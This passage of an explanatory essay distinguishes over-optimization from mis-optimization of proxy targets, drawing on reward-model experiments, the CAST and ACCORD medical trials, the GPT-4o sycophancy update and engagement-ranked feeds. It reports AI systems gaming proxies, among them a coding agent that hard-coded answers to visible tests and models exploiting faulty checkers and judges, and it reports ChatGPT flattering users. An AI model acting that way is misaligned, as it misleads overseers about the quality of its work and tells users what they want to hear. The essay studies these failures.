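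To test the data half of the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n achieved on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. These peaks rose almost linearly with √log M. The fit had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, which fell to about 0.95 to 0.96 when random noise made a third of the preferences disagree with the gold scores.

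For the smallest proxy without noise, √log M fit the results with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. But log M fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and it did slightly better than √log M when preferences were noisy. For the larger proxies without noise, √log M fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin. The experiment leaves little doubt that returns to data diminish very steeply, but the exact formula is less certain. If gains were strictly proportional to √log M, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise them by only 40%.

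The theorem describes the best anyone could do with the data. Past the limit, the formula levels off, so it can't predict how fast the gold score will fall if someone keeps following an imperfect proxy. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had produced. They leave tests with human preferences, and with training the language model, for future work.

### Turning points in recent training runs

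Researchers have now tested actual training runs, though with other kinds of proxy. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a second language model count how many of them an answer meets.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on a different set of medical questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's score had climbed to 72%.

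In a repeat of the experiment with science questions, the turning point again came near step 200, but continuing past it did far more harm. The stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Knowing when a decline begins is therefore not enough to predict how severe it will be.

Other rubric experiments show similar declines. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained on basic health and finance rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse, while models trained on more refined rubrics maintained their quality for much longer. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that training reward could rise while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell, partly because the training judge gave credit for required content that was completely missing from the answer.

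In all these runs, a language model still judged how good the answers were. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a case where success was measured by whether the answer was correct. A model that searched for information earned points for searching, citing sources and formatting, as well as for correctness. Reward and accuracy rose together early in training. Later, the reward was about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Points for correctness were the hardest to earn, and the model could earn the others without answering correctly.

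*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how a turning point can occur even if the exploit is available from the start. In its experiment, a faulty checker accepted both correct answers and certain wrong ones, and the system being trained could already produce both kinds. Correctness fell only late in training, while the acceptance rate was still rising. By then, the shift towards wrong answers that the checker accepted outweighed the benefit of getting more answers accepted.

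### Does a more capable system do more harm?

Gao's comparison of two language models suggested that capability makes little difference to the turning point. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a much larger effect. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In smaller tests, they varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

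For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents achieved less of the true reward. In four of those cases, the drop was abrupt. One of the four used the same kind of traffic proxy as Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator, rewarding high average speed instead of short commutes. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, slightly slowing everyone else. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which made the average journey longer.

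Pan and colleagues call such jumps *phase transitions*. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of the change. This is more worrying than Gao's smooth curves, where measurements at low pressure helped predict results at higher pressure.

The experiment depends on what they chose to call the true reward. In the glucose environment, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true goal was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which cost more than it saved. Many patients would call that a success. The other four declines don't rest on such a questionable choice, with the possible exception of the one in the COVID environment. There, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both infections and average restrictions low but might have angered the public. Whether that counts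 as a decline depends on how much public anger should matter.

Greater capability was sometimes harmless. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and did well on both rewards.

More recent experiments with language models also give mixed results. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that used those features together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models scored much higher than weaker ones on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller.

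The gap was larger for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst gaps wider. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. This is much closer to the adversarial behaviour that Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt.

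Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between an agent's visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an honest but mediocre programmer might also write features that work separately and fail together. A gap also doesn't prove that a turning point has passed, since the hidden score may still be rising, only more slowly than the visible one.

Other 2026 experiments found mixed effects of model size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that work with images and text, and found that larger ones exploited the reward less, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the most favourable conditions tested. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead found a size threshold for reward hacking in its environment. Models from three families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters,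 ended training with hacking rates of 45% to 50%.

A model's earlier training may matter as much as its size. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most ready-made models still improved on the true task when trained with an imperfect proxy. When the researchers first fine-tuned models on examples that included some cheating, most of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to exploit the proxy during the same training, and some stopped producing correct solutions they could produce before. Smaller models cheated less, but one of the larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly cheated at all.

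These results are compatible if greater capability makes a system better both at the task and at finding exploits. The effect on the goal then depends on which of the two is harder. In Pan's traffic simulation, merging was easy, and only larger networks discovered that stopping increased their reward. In SpecBench, making each feature pass its own test was easy, and only stronger models could build a program that worked as a whole. Nobody has tested this explanation across all these settings, but it suggests that developers should compare how hard it is to exploit a proxy with how hard it is to do the job properly.

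### What a simulated judge can and cannot show

With a simulated judge, an experimenter knows the exact goal and can measure it at every level of optimization pressure. Such experiments can compare proxies and show that a learned proxy can be useful at first and harmful later. But they don't establish how far a developer can safely optimize with real people, because the turning point depends on the proxy, the data and the training method as well as on what people want.

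The decline also occurs outside simulation. As Pan and colleagues note, Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that when a model over-optimized a learned reward for summarizing text, human judges considered its summaries worse.

But human judgments may also differ from human goals. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes prefer whatever looks right, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Their experiment measures only the mismatch between a proxy and its judge, not any further mismatch between the judge and what people actually want.

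A simulated judge may also share some of the proxy's errors. Gao's gold model and proxies had the same basic design, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to the real world. If both models score the same kind of bad answer too highly, producing more of those answers looks like progress, and the measured turning point comes later than the real one.

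Using a judge from a different developer, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces this risk. They argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would raise or lower its whole curve but couldn't make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. They concede that this doesn't rule out a bias that changes as the answers change. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly, then training models against deliberately weakened checkers. The resulting curves are trustworthy, but this method works only for tasks whose goal can be written down in full.

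Gao's riddle shows why the choice of judge matters. Out of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence defining a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so the extra searching had improved the result by the experiment's own standard.

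## How can one tell which failure is present?

The most direct test is to pursue the target less aggressively and see whether the goal rises above its baseline. Suppose someone measures the goal for two targets at three levels of pressure and gets these scores out of 100.

| | No pressure | Moderate pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Second target | 50 | 44 | 38 |

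Reducing pressure on the first target from high to moderate raises the goal's score from 45 to 60, well above where it began, so the target is useful but people pushed it too far. Reducing pressure on the second target raises the score only from 38 to 44, and the score returns to 50 only when nobody pursues the target at all, which points to a wrong target. Some improvement after easing off is therefore weak evidence of which failure is present, because both produce it.

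A single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish over-optimization from mis-optimization. It would show a fall from 50 to 45 for the first target and from 50 to 38 for the second. The size of the fall doesn't show which failure occurred, because a target pushed too far could produce the series 50, 60, 38, and a wrong target could produce 50, 47, 45. The comparison gives what Neth calls the actual proxy loss, but leaves out what happened in between.

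The middle measurement can also miss the peak. In the first worked example, where the goal was 10x − x², measurements at pressures of 0, 12 and 14 would give 0, −24 and −56. The target would look wrong, even though the goal reaches 25 at a pressure of 5. If moderate pressure does harm, it is worth trying much lower pressure before giving up on the target.

Small samples also make changes in score hard to detect. Suppose each score is the percentage of answers that judges accept. If they read 100 answers at each level, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 7 points, so neither the first target's 10-point rise nor the second's 6-point fall could be clearly distinguished from sampling noise. With 1,000 answers per level, the standard error drops to about 2.2 points.

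### Four shapes of curve

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derived four ways performance on the goal can change as optimization pressure increases in best-of-n and similar methods. It can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline steadily, or decline and then improve, which they call "reward grokking".

The shapes arise because drawing more outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With ten draws, an output at the 99th percentile of proxy score is about nine times as likely as with a single draw, and one at the median is about a fiftieth as likely. The average value of the goal therefore depends on how the goal changes as the proxy score rises.

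Khalaf and colleagues base their predictions on the slope of the goal at the two ends of this line. If the goal rises with the score at the bottom and falls with it at the top, for example, they predict that the average goal will rise and then fall. They state their theorem for any bounded goal, but it holds only if the goal changes direction at most once along the line. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of outputs are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, the next 0.99% are worth 0, and the top 0.01% are worth 1. The average goal is then 0.49 with one draw, 0.93 with six, 0.06 with 500 and 0.99 with 50,000, so it rises, falls and rises again.

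An extra draw also shifts weight along the whole line, so the effect of the first bit of pressure depends on whether higher scores tend to go with better outputs across everything the model ordinarily produces, not on the slope at the bottom alone. Khalaf and colleagues' own formula for a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses at random but favours higher scores, gives this condition as a covariance. With both corrections, the conditions are roughly as follows.

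| Shape | Goal and score across ordinary outputs | Goal among the very highest scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rise together | Still rises with the score | Neither failure |
| Rise, then fall | Rise together | Falls as the score rises | Over-optimization |
| Immediate decline | Move in opposite directions | Falls as the score rises | Mis-optimization |
| Decline, then improvement | Move in opposite directions | Rises with the score | Neither term fits well |

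The last shape complicates the basic test. If the goal score falls from 50 to 44 under moderate pressure, the target may be wrong, or more pressure might raise the score to 55. A score of 38 at high pressure makes a recovery less likely but doesn't rule one out at still higher pressure.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a related rule that lets a developer check for a turning point without changing the pressure. It covers systems that weight each output's probability by the exponential of its score. In such a system, a little more pressure improves performance on the goal if goal and score have a positive covariance among its current outputs, and worsens it if the covariance is negative. A developer can sample those outputs and check whether the higher-scoring ones still do better on the goal.

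If they are worse, more pressure will do harm, but the developer can't tell which failure is present without also checking a sample from the original system. If the covariance was positive at first and is negative now, the goal has passed a turning point. If it was negative at first too, the target was wrong from the start. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is based on a similar pair of checks.

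People often check only the original system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a positive correlation in ordinary data doesn't establish that a proxy is safe to maximize, and that designers need to validate the proxy under the optimization pressure it will face. The text generator in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* failed under such pressure despite a strong correlation in its ordinary output.

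### Errors present at the start

A proxy's scores can be far from the truth without doing harm if the error is constant, as with the kitchen scale that always reads heavy. Wahi therefore separates the *proxy gap* at the start, meaning the average score minus the average true value, from the gap that optimization adds, which is zero when the error is constant.

Wahi illustrates the difference with a calculation over five invented outputs and reports no new language model experiments. The outputs are worth 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the system produces them 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Proxy A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but gives its highest scores to the two rare ones. Proxy B gives its highest score to the most common output, which is worthless. The table shows the results of best-of-n with each proxy.

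| Draws | Score, proxy A | Goal, proxy A | Score, proxy B | Goal, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Proxy A leads to over-optimization. Results peak at eight draws and are below the baseline from 87 draws onwards. Proxy B leads to mis-optimization, since even a second draw makes the result worse. Both proxies overrate bad outputs, but A's mistakes concern outputs the system rarely produces, so it takes repeated draws to bring them out. B's worst mistake concerns the output the system produces most often.

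The gap between proxy and goal is a poor guide to either failure. With proxy A, it grows from about zero to 0.10 over the first eight draws, while the goal more than doubles. A growing gap therefore means that optimization is selecting outputs that the proxy overrates, but the goal may still be rising. A large initial gap is also ambiguous. Proxy B starts with a gap of 0.44 and optimizing it does harm at once, but optimizing a proxy that scored every output 0.44 too high would do no harm. The correlation with the goal across ordinary outputs distinguishes the two proxies much better, at 0.93 for A and −0.43 for B.

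The gap also has no meaning unless score and goal use the same scale. Wahi recommends reporting the two separately even when they do.

### What a plateau means

The goal may decline even as the score levels off. With proxy A, increasing the number of draws from 64 to 256 raises the score only from 0.93 to 0.98 but roughly halves the goal, from 0.35 to 0.18.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared warning signs of over-optimization in a simulation of many training runs, some of which over-optimized. A rule that stopped a run when its training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the over-optimizing runs and also stopped 25% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped a run after two consecutive falls in a separate measure of quality caught 99% and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. The researchers had programmed the loss to level off at about the same stage in both kinds of run,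 so these percentages mainly reflect their assumptions. The simulation is more useful for showing how often to measure quality. When quality was checked only once every 30% of the way through training, the second rule had too few checks to save significant computing time.

Performance on the goal itself can level off for at least three reasons. The system may already do about as well as it can. Losses may be cancelling out continued gains, as happens around any turning point. Or training may have stalled near mediocre outputs although much better ones exist.

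*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that this kind of stall can happen even if the target *is* the goal. In its simplest model, training promotes an output at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. The system produces the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. Their advantages are similar, at about 1.6 and 1.8, but training promotes the mediocre output 89 times as fast because it is 100 times as common.

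As the mediocre output takes over, the best one becomes even rarer. Once nearly every output is mediocre, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best output has an advantage of only 0.2. That advantage is multiplied by the output's tiny probability, so almost nothing changes. If the best output is rare enough at the start, the delay can be arbitrarily long.

The paper found similar behaviour in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt had two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb, and a response was correct only if it met both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for meeting both could lead it to learn both. When the two requirements were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the model learned both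 requirements quickly with half credit but failed to learn them without it.

In a stall like this, easing off would make the result worse, so the basic test correctly finds no turning point, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong. A developer can learn more by looking at individual outputs. If a few thousand samples from the original model include some that are far better than the plateau, the system can still improve. Separate averages for different kinds of question or user may reveal gains and losses that cancel out in the overall average.

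### Can a proxy be cleared in advance?

Designers wouldn't need to test a proxy under optimization pressure if they could prove beforehand that it was safe. Skalse and colleagues offer a standard for such a proof. They call a proxy unhackable if it never prefers the worse of two policies, though it may rate the two as equal.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

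The first proxy passes only because the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Suppose the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. The proxy now ranks the worse option higher, so it is hackable too.

The same thing happens very generally when policies can vary continuously. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains this with gradients. At any policy, there is one direction of change that raises the proxy fastest and one that raises the true reward fastest. Unless these directions coincide, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are a constant reward and a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem remains even among only the policies that score nearly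 as high as possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

With a finite list of policies, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds an exception that Skalse and colleagues' theorem left out. When the policies differ along only one dimension, any reward must rise steadily along that dimension, fall steadily or stay constant, so there may be no such proxy. Even when one exists, a designer has to know how the true reward ranks the policies to confirm that the proxy is unhackable.

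Unhackability is little help in diagnosis. Wahi's proxies A and B are both hackable, though optimizing one of them can more than double the goal's value. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that no optimizer is likely to encounter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and get a low score for it, but the robot is unlikely to learn to solve climate change.

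### Obstacles in practice

All these tests require measurements of the goal, which are usually hard to get. Best-of-n is a partial exception, because it only changes how often the original model's outputs appear. Someone who has both the score and the true value for a large sample of those outputs can calculate the whole curve without running the system at each level of pressure. Khalaf and colleagues did this with about 10 million answers, which was feasible because they used a reward model instead of human judges. But the far end of the curve still depends on very few outputs. At 1,000 draws, the top 0.1% of outputs carry 63% of the weight, and in a sample of 10,000 that is only ten outputs.

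Developers can also use an automatic detector of reward hacking as a substitute warning sign. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested one on a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to be much better when training stopped once the detector indicated a problem than when it continued. Stopping at that point also did better than a KL penalty. But such a detector can only suggest when to stop. The researchers still had to compare the model's answers with those from before training to find out whether the target had helped at all.

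Harm may also arrive late. Suppose a company gives its sales staff a monthly target, and customers who bought something unsuitable take a year to leave. The measure of its real goal might be 60 in the first months and 45 a year later, with no change in pressure. The target may have been doing harm from the first month, even though the later drop looks like a turning point. Keeping the pressure constant and continuing to measure would reveal the delay. Easing off can also mislead, because the goal may not recover at first. Last year's customers will go on leaving for a while, and staff who have learned to push unsuitable products may not stop. Developers have an easier time with a trained model, because they can go back to a saved earlier version.

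Other causes can produce either pattern. Suppose an organization raises the pressure once a year on the second target from the start of this section, whose scores would otherwise be 50, 44 and 38. If a boom adds 16 points in the second year and 7 in the third, the recorded scores will be 50, 60 and 45, the same as the first target's. The organization can avoid this problem by running all three levels of pressure at the same time and assigning people or branches to them at random, provided the groups don't affect one another.

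Finally, the check can become a target. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of a model on a check with a standard error of 2 points. Every version has a true score of 44, down from a baseline of 50. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring version will appear to score about 50.5, so the check will hide the decline. *The random analyst* (2026) proves that the reported result can be biased even when the developer selects by a different score that is only weakly correlated with the check's errors, if the search covers enough candidates.

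Wahi makes a similar point about test questions that developers set aside for monitoring. Once the results repeatedly influence which version they keep or when they stop, the questions have become part of the optimization, even if the system never sees them. A final set that nobody has used avoids this, but the failures it can reveal depend on what is new about it. New questions marked by the same judge can expose a system that has memorized the old ones, but may miss one that exploits the judge's weaknesses. A new judge marking the old questions can expose that exploitation, but may miss memorization.

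## How do the two failures combine in real systems?

Medicine has some of the clearest evidence about bad targets because researchers running a randomized trial can measure the real goal, such as survival, as well as the number doctors are trying to improve. In two large trials, one of heart drugs and one of diabetes treatment, doctors changed the number as intended, but more patients died. The heart trial looks like mis-optimization. The diabetes trial looks at first like over-optimization, but researchers disagree about why the patients died.

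### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, people who have frequent early extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three of them: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

The investigators enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients reached this stage. A failure to suppress extra beats therefore can't explain the result, since everyone in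 the main trial had already responded to one of the drugs.

The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, although the drugs were supposed to prevent such deaths.

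The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to enroll patients at higher risk, who presumably had more to gain. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it. Among those who continued longer, 49 on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had an arrest because of an irregular heartbeat, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

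The most obvious explanation is that extra heartbeats predict death but suppressing them doesn't prevent it, which is the causal mechanism described earlier. But suppressing them may have been harmless, or even helpful, while the drugs killed people in some other way. Another 17 patients on encainide or flecainide died of other heart problems, mainly shock after a new heart attack, compared with 5 on placebo, and the investigators could not explain the difference. On that reading, the target was incomplete because it covered only heartbeats and left out the drugs' other effects on a damaged heart.

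CAST also compared only treatment with placebo, so it can't rule out a benefit from a much lower dose. Mis-optimization is still a fairly safe inference, since three drugs hit the target and none saved lives. That inference covers only patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, for example to people with heart-muscle disease who had never had a heart attack.

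### Lowering blood sugar

Doctors track diabetes with a blood test called HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their average age was 62 and their median HbA1c was 8.1%. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in half of them and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other half. The two groups reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%.

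In 2008, about three and a half years into a planned five, the investigators stopped the intensive treatment because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The lower limit is barely above 1, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than in CAST, where encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by a preliminary estimated 2.5 (interval 1.6 to 4.5).

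ACCORD's main outcome measure combined deaths from cardiovascular disease with nonfatal heart attacks and strokes. By that measure, the intensive group did slightly better, with 352 patients affected versus 371 (hazard ratio 0.90, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.04). But the combined figure masked a 35% rise in cardiovascular deaths, so nonfatal events must have become less common.

Earlier evidence had favoured lowering blood sugar. A British trial, UKPDS, brought the median HbA1c of people with newly diagnosed diabetes to 7.0%, compared with 7.9% under conventional treatment. Stricter control reduced damage to small blood vessels. It did not significantly reduce deaths overall, but *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* reports that overweight patients who took the drug metformin had a 36% lower risk of dying. Blood sugar and risk may be related differently in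 the UKPDS and ACCORD patients, because the UKPDS patients were about nine years younger and ACCORD's had lived with diabetes for about ten years. This complicates the suggestion, from comparing the two trials, that further lowering starts to do harm somewhere around 7%.

*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two other trials of intensive treatment in established diabetes.

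| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Deaths with intensive treatment | 22% higher | 7% lower (not significant) | 6.5% higher (not significant) |
| Patients with severe low blood sugar, intensive and standard | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 21.1% and 9.9% |

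ADVANCE reached the same 6.4% as ACCORD without extra deaths, so that level of blood sugar can't be lethal in itself. But ADVANCE's patients started much closer to that level and needed a drop of only 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 in ACCORD. Defining pressure as how hard doctors had to push to reach the level, rather than as the level itself, fits the deaths better, because ACCORD's doctors had to push far harder. VADT required an even bigger drop and had no clear rise in deaths, but it was probably too small to detect an increase the size of ACCORD's.

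Low blood sugar seemed a likely cause of the extra deaths, since severe episodes were three times as common in ACCORD's intensive group. Bonds, Miller and colleagues estimated in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* (2010) that episodes needing medical help accounted for 3.4% of deaths in the intensive group and 5.4% in the standard group. Applied to the death counts above, those shares are about 9 and 11 deaths. Even the top of their range for the intensive group, 12.3%, would be about 32 deaths, well below the 54 extra. The estimate covers only recorded episodes, so it could miss someone who died alone at night. A 2026 review, *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, still says researchers linked the harm to low blood sugar, but adds that other factors, such as an HbA1c above 8.5% at entry,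 independently predicted death.

Another analysis, *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (2010), suggests that low blood sugar was not the cause. It found that the extra risk was associated with an HbA1c that stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. The physician Edward Boyko, whose editorial Kalvaitis quotes, suggested that the harm might come from continuing intensive treatment in patients who weren't responding to it. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the trial randomized which treatment strategy patients got but not how their blood sugar responded, and those who didn't respond may have been sicker to begin with.

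*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* goes further and reports that intensive therapy protected against death, after a statistical adjustment for patients who switched treatments. Such adjustments depend on assumptions about why patients switched, so they are weaker evidence than the original comparison. The adjusted analysis also addresses a different question from the one a doctor faces, which is whether to *aim* below 6% in a patient like ACCORD's. The trial tested that decision directly.

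If ACCORD is a case of over-optimization, doctors probably overdid the treatment, and low blood sugar may have caused little of the harm. Even this is an inference. ACCORD had no group that received less than the standard treatment, so nobody measured whether moderate treatment helped these patients.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

AI companies rarely publish anything as thorough as these trials, but OpenAI published two accounts of an update to GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

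OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training in more detail. OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

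The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company does not say what that signal measured.

The ratings were partly a poor signal and partly a usable one with too much weight. They contain real information because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and someone who rates an answer immediately can't yet know whether its advice was good. These flaws exist at any weight, but whether they affect behaviour depends on the other signals.

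Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT whether to invest their savings in a weak business plan, and the model can give one of three answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total with ratings at weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but curt | 9 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Candid and kind | 8 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9.5 | 23 |

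Without the ratings, training favours the curt answer. With a weight between 0.25 and 1 on the ratings, it favours the candid answer, which is an improvement, but at higher weights it favours flattery.

Weakening the primary signal has the same effect as strengthening the ratings. With the ratings weighted at 0.6, the candid answer scores 11.6 and the flattering one 10.4. If another change halves the influence of the primary signal, the flattering answer wins by 7.9 to 7.6, even though the weight on the ratings is still 0.6.

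OpenAI's description sounds most like this last case, where a signal with a known flaw gained influence because several changes together removed the restraints on it. But OpenAI has not published the weights or any results at other weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

The tests before launch had a similar flaw. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a small user trial. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on which of two answers people preferred. A more flattering model would probably do better on both, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the fault that the new reward had introduced.

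### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies choose which posts to show by predicting what each user will like, share, reply to or linger over, but people may engage with posts they would rather not see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between what people engage with and what they want to see on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then read all these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more posts like them.

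Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent posts from accounts they followed. But they rated its *political* posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political posts from those accounts. The political posts the algorithm chose were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier, and its choices as a whole showed more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement algorithm, so it was succeeding at its target.

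So the same target was slightly useful for posts in general but harmful for political ones, which the overall average hid. The audit compared only one strength of engagement ranking with none, so it can't show whether weaker ranking would have improved the selection of political posts. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A later audit suggests which part of engagement may be at fault. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in autumn 2024, after Twitter had become X. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the values each user claimed to hold. They expressed the match as a correlation, where 1 means the two rankings of values matched perfectly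 and −1 means they were exact opposites.

People's values correlated moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

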